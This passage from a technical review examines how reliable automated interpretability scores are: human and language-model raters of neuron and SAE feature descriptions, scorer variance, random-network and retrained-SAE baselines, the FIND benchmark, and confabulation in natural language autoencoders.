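| 2 yes, 1 no | 26% | 0.7% | 87% |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 0.8% | 0.01% | 13% |

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If three workers all mistake an ibex for an ordinary goat, the calculation treats their shared mistake as strong evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that workers without expert knowledge may favour simple descriptions over specialized ones.

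In the pilot, SigLIP's labels alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. Combining SigLIP's labels with human ratings worked best for budgets of 100 to 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above that. The pilot used clear concepts, which probably helped SigLIP, so human ratings might become worthwhile at smaller budgets for obscure concepts.

### Which description methods did best

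Linear Explanations, here limited to one concept per neuron, picks the concept whose presence best predicts the activations. CLIP-Dissect also picks from a list, and INVERT picks from the dataset's class labels. The other two methods use language models to write free text. Describe-and-Dissect summarises the images that activate the neuron most, while MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test hypotheses.

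| Average correlation (ResNet-50 / ViT-B/16) | Same prior for all images | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 / 0.102 | 0.180 / 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 / 0.093 | 0.136 / 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 / 0.064 | 0.147 / 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 / 0.069 | 0.118 / 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 / 0.056 | 0.099 / 0.126 |

All the averages are low, although a few neurons in ViT-B/16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on mountain goats. The language-model methods did not outperform the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the language-model methods rely on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because their descriptions vary more in quality.

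Linear Explanations came first in every analysis, but the size of its lead depends on the prior. On ViT-B/16, it led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with the SigLIP prior and by only 0.008 without it (p = 0.43). The tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to pick its concepts, so its descriptions and the labels could share SigLIP's mistakes. The results hardly changed with a prior from SigLIP 2, but that is a newer version of the same model and may share many of those mistakes. The analysis that uses the same prior for all images is safer, and it doesn't clearly separate the top two methods on either network.

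Agreement between workers was low. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to several raters, was 0.40 in the pilot, 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Three of the researchers also rated images for the pilot neurons and reached 0.77, so more careful raters would probably agree more often.

Kappa could have fallen from 0.40 to 0.19 even if the workers were equally careful, because it also falls when descriptions fit fewer of the sampled images. If two workers each make independent mistakes on 13% of images, their expected kappa is 0.44 when the concept is present in 20% of the images and 0.19 when it is present in 5%. When the concept is rarer, a larger share of their yes votes are mistakes.

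### Judging features without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, score features without using descriptions, which removes the description as a source of error. In their intruder task, a rater sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate a given SAE feature. Active tokens are highlighted in the other four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

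Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% when the four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. They then gave the task to language models and calculated how closely the models' success rates on individual features matched their own.

| Rater | Correlation with humans | Correlation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
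|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.83 | – |

The stronger models agree more with one another than with people, but much of this gap may come from noise in the human scores. The humans judged only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, while the models judged 100. With 15 sets, a success rate of 64% has a standard error of 0.12. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.22 across features, scores from a person and a model of identical ability would correlate at only about 0.88. Replacing a person with a strong model therefore probably adds little error on this task, although using Llama 3.1 8B adds a lot.

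The two humans' scores correlated at 0.87 across 40 features, with only three to five sets per feature. They probably judged the same sets, because a correlation this high on different sets would require nearly every feature to be either perfectly clear or completely opaque. If so, differences in the difficulty of particular passages raised the correlation as though they were differences between features.

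Detection and fuzzing both require a description, unlike the intruder task, but detection scores correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48, while fuzzing scores correlated at 0.77. Poor descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that the active tokens are highlighted in the intruder task and in fuzzing, but not in detection. Paulo and Belrose also tested a score that uses an embedding model to measure how similar a feature's activating passages are to one another. Before they trained the model to take account of the highlighting, its scores correlated with detection at 0.60 and with the human scores at 0.42. After training, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.78.

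The intruder task can also help locate errors in a pipeline. If people can find the intruder but the detection score is low, the feature has a recognisable pattern, so the error is more likely to come from the description or the scorer.

### Close ratings with an ICC near zero

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about parts of neural networks using structured records called Manifestation Units. Nine people rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and faithfulness. The raters seem to agree by one measure but not at all by others.

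| Average over the seven qualities | Answers about an image generator | Answers about an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Pairs of ratings within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Identical pairs of ratings | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |

Chouman and colleagues regard the proportion of ratings within one point of each other as strong practical agreement. They attribute the low ICCs to calibration, because experts' ratings were 0.41 points lower than beginners' for the image generator and 0.65 points lower for the classifier.

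However, ratings that cluster around 4 will often be within one point of each other by chance. Suppose every rater ignored the answers and gave a 5 in 33% of cases, a 4 in 41%, a 3 in 20%, a 2 in 5% and a 1 in 1%. The average rating would be 4.0. Two raters would give identical ratings 32% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time, which almost exactly matches the study.

The difference between experts and beginners is also too small to explain the ICCs. For the image generator, removing differences in strictness would raise the ICC to 0.50 only if they made up about 87% of the total variance. If the ratings are spread as in the example, the gaps between expertise groups account for about 6% of the variance for the image generator and 13% for the classifier.

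A more likely explanation is restricted range, meaning the answers hardly differed in quality. With the same spread of ratings, an ICC of 0.066 implies that the answers' true quality had a standard deviation of only about 0.23 points. If the study had included enough bad answers to raise this to 1 point, the same rating errors would have produced an ICC of about 0.57. The raters might therefore be able to tell good answers from bad ones, but not to rank mostly good ones.

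Language-model judges gave higher ratings than people. For the image generator, the overall average was 4.60 from Claude Opus, 4.25 from GPT-5.1 and 4.01 from the human raters. The gap between Claude Opus and the humans is more than twice the estimated standard deviation of the answers' quality, so the number of answers that pass a fixed cut-off would vary greatly with the judge.

### Model judges on other tasks

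No published generalizability study appears to have had several language models score the same feature descriptions. The closest studies are of safety ratings and psychiatric interviews, so their percentages may not apply to feature descriptions.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing uses generalizability theory to separate the errors in LLM pipelines, an approach named "total evaluation error". Three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses to safety-benchmark prompts were acceptable.

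| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Under 0.5% |

These are shares of the variance of an average. Averaging largely cancels item-by-judge disagreement but not a judge's general strictness. By Messing's formula, item-by-judge disagreement would contribute more than 50 times as much variance to a single rating as general strictness. The choice of judge could therefore affect the average mainly through differences in strictness, and individual ratings mainly through disagreement about particular items.

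Wording had almost no overall effect, but the interaction shows that the same change affected judges differently. The result also depends on which wordings count as equivalent. On a multiple-choice benchmark, differences among four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

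Using more items can make confidence intervals from a single judge and wording more misleading, because the intervals narrow around the result for that combination. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Averaging over three judges and five wordings also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

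In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 open models rate 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. Lin combined the models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to create 880 raters, and compared their results with a questionnaire the interviewees had completed. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total symptom scores, compared with 10.5% for lasting differences between interviewees.

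Each rater's answers for the eight symptoms were usually consistent with one another, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.91. Across raters, however, alpha had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). A model's eight answers can all reflect one general impression of a person, whether or not that impression is right. Among configurations of the same model, the median correlation between alpha and accuracy was higher, at 0.51.

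Agreement across rewordings was a better predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters. It can help detect fragile raters but may not identify the best one. When Lin used it to choose a configuration for each model and tested the choices on new interviews, the chosen configurations beat a fixed neutral prompt for only 5 of the 11 models.

Lin also found that lists of top scorers were unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found for features. When reasonably accurate raters each selected the highest-scoring 10% of interviewees, any two raters differed on 46% of their selections. All the models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so current frontier models might agree more closely.

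### Why a reliability of 1.000 can mean nothing

Running a scorer twice with the same prompt is an easy way to check its consistency, but it doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model score 20 short answers twice. The scores were identical, so the reliability was 1.000, but Zhu notes that the reliability would have been the same however good or bad the judge was.

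A language model picks each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Even a scorer that ignored the description and answered yes to every passage longer than 20 words would give the same scores in both runs, and its scores would differ between units because some units have longer passages than others.

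More generally, let σ²(f) be the variance between units, σ²(fj) the variance from the scorer's own reactions to particular units, and σ²(e) the variance between runs. The correlation between two runs is then

[σ²(f) + σ²(fj)] / [σ²(f) + σ²(fj) + σ²(e)].

This equals 1 whenever σ²(e) is zero, even if σ²(f) is also zero and the scores consist entirely of the scorer's repeated mistakes.

How much a language model's ratings vary between repeats depends heavily on the temperature. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that graded essays at a temperature of 0.7, which caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model. Some variance can remain at a temperature of 0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade bar-exam essays three times each at that setting. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured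 by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement between the models was lower, at 0.76 to 0.82.

Repeated runs with some randomness can help indicate how accurate a rater is. In Lin's study, the expected agreement between two runs at a temperature of 1 had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy across raters, perhaps because models that are unsure of an answer give different ones on different runs. Running the models at a temperature of 0 hides this uncertainty.

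Internal consistency can also mislead because it depends partly on how much the rated answers differ in quality. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, the counterpart of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends a minimum reliability of 0.7 and treats lower values as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that a good judge could fail this test because the samples were too similar.

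Zhu concludes that measuring a judge's error requires either correct labels or varying how the judging is done, such as by using several wordings of the instruction. In a simulation of a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, three wordings yielded an average dependability of 0.865, whereas repeating one wording would give 1.000. But the estimates from 90% of the simulated studies fell between 0.67 and 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

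### Consequences for scoring feature descriptions

No study has measured scorer variance directly, so applying these findings to feature descriptions is an inference. The most important consequence is that, when a pipeline uses one fixed scorer, the apparent variance between units includes that scorer's biases for or against particular units. In the invented G-study with two describers, the variance between units was 0.040. If a quarter of this came from the scorer, the generalizability coefficient for one description per unit would be 0.40 for someone who reused the same scorer, but 0.30 for someone who used a different one.

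Extra sample sets and describers don't remove this error. With five sample sets and two describers, the coefficient would be 0.75 with the same scorer and 0.57 with a new one. Averaging over three scorers would raise the 0.57 to 0.65. Adding scorers takes relatively little extra work because they can all use the same descriptions and test passages.

When researchers use the same scorer to compare SAE architectures, the scorer's general strictness cancels out. The comparison is still biased if the scorer is better at recognising the kind of feature that one architecture tends to produce.

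Activations can't serve as the correct labels for measuring a scorer's errors. If a scorer rejects an activating passage about a late flight because the description mentions only trains, it has applied the description correctly, and the error is in the description. To measure the scorer's error rates, researchers could have people judge whether passages fit the description, without regard to the activations. They could also use descriptions that a computer can check, such as "contains the word 'stop'", although scorers probably make fewer errors on such simple descriptions than on abstract ones.

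A small first G-study of scorers could use 200 units, four scorers from different developers and five wordings of the scoring prompt. It would take 4,000 scored batches of passages, fewer than the 5,970 model calls in van der Ben and colleagues' draw experiment on Pythia. The descriptions and passages should stay fixed, so that differences between scores for the same unit come only from the scoring. The units should vary widely in how well their descriptions fit, and researchers could guarantee some bad fits by giving a few units descriptions written for other units.

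## Tests against random networks, retrained features and known answers

Even a description score that stays the same with new passages, describers and scorers shows only that the description predicts activations. Researchers often want to conclude more, such as that the network has learned the concept or that an SAE feature is a real part of how the network works. To test these conclusions, they have scored features of networks with random weights, retrained SAEs to see which features reappear, and constructed data and functions with known answers.

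### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of those models. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
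|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

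In every version except the control, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. For Pythia 6.9B, the AUCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smaller models, the pattern held for larger and smaller SAEs and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

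The main exception was the smallest models, whose random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an older finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A common reply is that random networks score well because they have many single-token features, which are the easiest to describe. One feature of the untrained Pythia 6.9B is active on "papers" whether the passage is about abrasive papers, students' essays or a vehicle's documents, so a scorer needs only the word to predict its activations.

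Heap and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. They measured the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well. Average entropy also rose with depth in the trained model and stayed lower in the random ones.

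A random network predictably preserves information about single tokens. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a long, mostly zero vector and D maps it to a shorter, dense one, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can find the same sparse structure before and after the multiplication. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments random networks kept the sparse structure or strengthened it.

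The reply explains why the scores are similar, but it doesn't make the average more informative. Suppose half of a trained network's features each respond to a single token and score 0.90, while the rest respond to broader patterns and score 0.80. Suppose also that 80% of a random network's features are single-token features scoring 0.90, and the rest score 0.60. The averages are 0.85 and 0.84, although the networks differ greatly in the features that most interest researchers. Reporting scores separately for single-token and broader features would reveal the difference.

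The random networks' scores are correct, since "papers" does predict when that feature is active, but they are poor evidence of learning. The result is also weak evidence against SAEs, which may be accurately describing how a random network passes on the structure of its input. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned.

Their examples also show describers failing on very easy features. In a fully randomized network, one feature activates on "Stark" in all its top passages, in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. This is clearly describer error, because the passages all contain "Stark".

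### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized part of the SAE. The encoder (W_E in the earlier formula) determines when a feature is active, and the decoder (W_D) gives the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

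- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting points must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by detection, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. The headline averages are 0.87 for a baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and the detailed results list 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Chance is 0.50, so the baseline's margin over chance is more than 90% of the trained SAE's.

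The other measures in the table are explained variance (how well the SAE rebuilds the activations), probing (how well a single feature identifies a concept) and editing (how cleanly a change to the features alters one fact in the model's output). The figures are for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

| | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
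| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match the trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across all their tests with three training runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The description scores come from one run, so we don't know how much the gap of 0.03 would vary between runs.

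Training can also turn each feature in the Soft-Frozen Decoder a long way towards something meaningful, so the features are not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for descriptions, because descriptions are about when a unit is active, and only this baseline sets that at random. It scored much worse than the trained encoder, so description scores do distinguish the two in this comparison. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which means its average can't exceed about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. But a researcher who called every feature above 0.7 interpretable would also count about three in ten random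 encoder directions as interpretable.

### Artificial data with known features

To check whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up known directions. They used 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They made one dataset in which all the true features were equally common and another, closer to real networks, in which some were thousands of times more common than others.

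| True features recovered | Equal frequencies | Very unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK's 99.9% shows that the first task was solvable. The three other architectures still explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal frequencies, every architecture found mainly the most common features. The three weaker architectures also did worse than TopK on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which the true features are correlated.

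These results concern the SAE, not the describer, because the artificial features have no meaning to describe. They show that a description could be entirely accurate even if the SAE feature it describes corresponds to nothing in the data. It is not known how often this happens in language models. TopK's advantage did not hold on Gemma, where its frozen baselines came as close to its trained SAE as the other architectures' baselines did to theirs.

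### SAEs trained with different seeds

Without known answers, researchers can at least check whether retraining an SAE produces the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

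By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Paulo and Belrose also described every feature in two of the Pythia SAEs and scored the descriptions by detection. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores on average, but some that appeared in only one scored well too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its cosine similarity with its nearest partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, and the partner's description was about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because the scores differed so much, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

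Features can also change substantially without a consistent change in their description scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Description scores did not improve consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

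A retrained SAE may not learn the same features, and whether this matters depends on what the descriptions are for. If a laboratory releases one SAE and uses its features to search text, the features are fixed, and a description of one can be perfectly reliable. If the laboratory instead claims that the *language model* has a feature for late trains, the SAE's training seed becomes a facet, because another seed would have been equally acceptable. The usual G-study can't include this facet, since the late-train feature may not exist in the next SAE to receive a second score. The object of measurement would have to be the concept. Researchers could train several SAEs, describe each one's features independently, and count how many SAEs contain a feature whose description leads to the same predictions. Neurons don't have this problem as long as the language model stays the same.

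Some features that count as different may still respond to much the same text. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, with cosines of about 0.8. If directions in two SAEs started out unrelated and each turned that far towards the same target, their cosine with each other would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they would fail the test for a shared feature. Comparing the features' activations on the same text would be a better way to check whether they match than comparing their weights.

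### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. The average feature recurred in about three quarters of them. This is higher than the 42% figure, but a match required only similar decoder weights, and the model and SAE were different.

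Removing the recurring, or stable, features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

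Unstable features together span nearly the same region of the activation space in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. Each SAE divides that region differently, much as two people could describe the same flat map using differently rotated axes. For such features, it may make more sense to describe the region than the individual features. More training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

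Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Feature stability fell sharply, although descriptions could still get high detection scores. Stability therefore distinguished the random network from a trained one, which Heap and colleagues had found description scores could fail to do.

Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, but one may be enough to predict which features will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used six statistics from a single training run on Pythia 70M to distinguish stable from unstable features, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how similar a feature's decoder direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours, with an AUC of 0.82. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They left out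 features that recurred in only some of the SAEs, which made the task easier.

They also found that stability depends heavily on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active features and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256, where most features were hardly ever active.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger SAEs add rarer features while keeping the most common ones. In two embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These findings fit the results on artificial data, where SAEs also found the most common features first, and suggest that descriptions of common features are the safest to generalize from. The low overlap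 in Llama is consistent with these findings, since a large SAE has many rare features that may not recur.

Recurrence can mislead in the same way as other forms of reliability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines archetypal SAEs, a design that had seemed unusually stable across seeds. In the original comparison, every run started from the same decoder weights, so the runs could agree even if the design did nothing to stabilize them. The studies by Gerasimov, Lim and their colleagues varied the starting weights but kept the training data in the same order, which probably also made features easier to match.

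SAEs could also make the same mistake with every seed. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs almost equally stable, with 52% of features recurring in nearly every run. On the artificial data with equal frequencies, TopK recovered nearly all the true features and BatchTopK almost none. Either the artificial data are a poor guide to GPT-2, or stability is weak evidence of which architecture finds the right features. Training methods that make features more similar across seeds, such as *Aligned Training* (2026), therefore also need a test with known answers.

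### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (2023) is a benchmark that tests describers on functions researchers constructed, so the correct description of each is known. Some resemble a unit's activation in that they take a word and return a number between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the word relates to a hidden concept such as road transport. Others return a fact about the input, such as a country's capital, but may return "undefined" for countries in one region, such as Asia. The benchmark also includes numerical functions and functions that transform text.

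To score a description of a concept, a language model picked which of three words fit the description. For a relation, it picked from three pairs of inputs and outputs. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The describers either chose their own inputs, read a fixed set of examples, or started with the examples and then chose more inputs.

| Success rate | Own inputs | Fixed examples | Examples, then own inputs |
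|---|---|---|---|
| **Concepts** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| **Relations** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

These models are from 2023, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons are still useful, because every function has a correct description and low scores can't be due to polysemanticity or a badly trained SAE. GPT-4 described the same concepts much better when it had examples. Without them, it tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Experiments helped most when the describer started with examples, as it did in the SAGE system.

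The benchmark also reveals errors that a lenient scorer would miss. GPT-4 described the road-transport function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, although the function had returned 0.98 for "bus" and only 0.13 for "train". For functions that transform text, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time when a model chose among examples, but its code gave exactly the right outputs 23% of the time.

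A benchmark also needs functions that have no clear answer, such as ones that respond to an arbitrary list of words, so that researchers can distinguish these cases from describer error. These functions would serve the same purpose as the false neurons in the proposed test on GPT-2 XL. Researchers could then give several describers different examples of each function, as in a G-study. If descriptions of the single-concept functions disagreed, the describers or their examples would have to be the cause.

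## Reliability of systems that describe a single activation

A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn one activation vector directly into text. Given the vector for "delayed" in "The 8:15 train was delayed again", it might write that the passage is a complaint about a late train, that the train was leaving from Waterloo, and that an apology will probably follow. Such a description covers one moment in the processing of one text, whereas the descriptions discussed so far summarise a unit's behaviour over many passages.

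A verbalizer needs no example passages, so the sample set is not a source of error, but other sources remain. The verbalizer picks its words partly at random, so two descriptions generated from the same vector can differ. The claims may also change if the vector comes from a different token, such as "again" instead of "delayed", or if the verbalizer is retrained or has a different design.

### Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles

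Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) date from May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied them to three Claude models. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One is the verbalizer, and the other is a reconstructor, which has to recover the vector from the text alone. Each training step works as follows:

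1. The researchers run text through the original model and record the activation vector h at one position and one layer, often about two thirds of the way through.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer writes a description.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the smaller the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is, and the reconstructor's weights change to reduce the same distance.

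The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E stands for the mean over many vectors. Always guessing h̄ would give 0, and perfect recovery would give 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training with the reward then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting from the initial style helps keep the text readable, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true.

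Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer a question about a vector, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on vectors for which they already know the answers. The wording of the question is therefore another facet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also argue that an oracle's false answers are harder to spot, because it can build a plausible answer from the question. For example, an oracle can guess when asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, so an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence.

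### How many of the claims are unsupported

NLAs often invent details. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the input was a rhyme about a carrot, but the description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plot how often their NLAs make false claims about the input, but in their written discussion they describe the rate only as substantial and roughly flat over training.

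Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, published figures in September 2026 for the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They measured three properties separately, using a language model as judge and restricting what it could see each time:

- **Usefulness.** The judge sees only the description and answers questions about the original text, such as its topic, or picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates.
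- **Support.** The judge sees the description and the original text, splits the description into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- **Writing quality.** The judge sees only the description and counts unclear wording, internal contradictions and filler.

Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet the judge correctly classified 79% to 86% of the original texts from the descriptions alone, and picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

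One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", and the description gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the passage gives a performer's real name. Two of the invented surnames resemble "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor get closer to the right vector.

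The 76% to 93% range probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it. NLA descriptions contain many predictions about what comes next, and a correct prediction that an apology will follow could count as unsupported. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by grading only claims about the text so far, so error rates from the two papers are not comparable.

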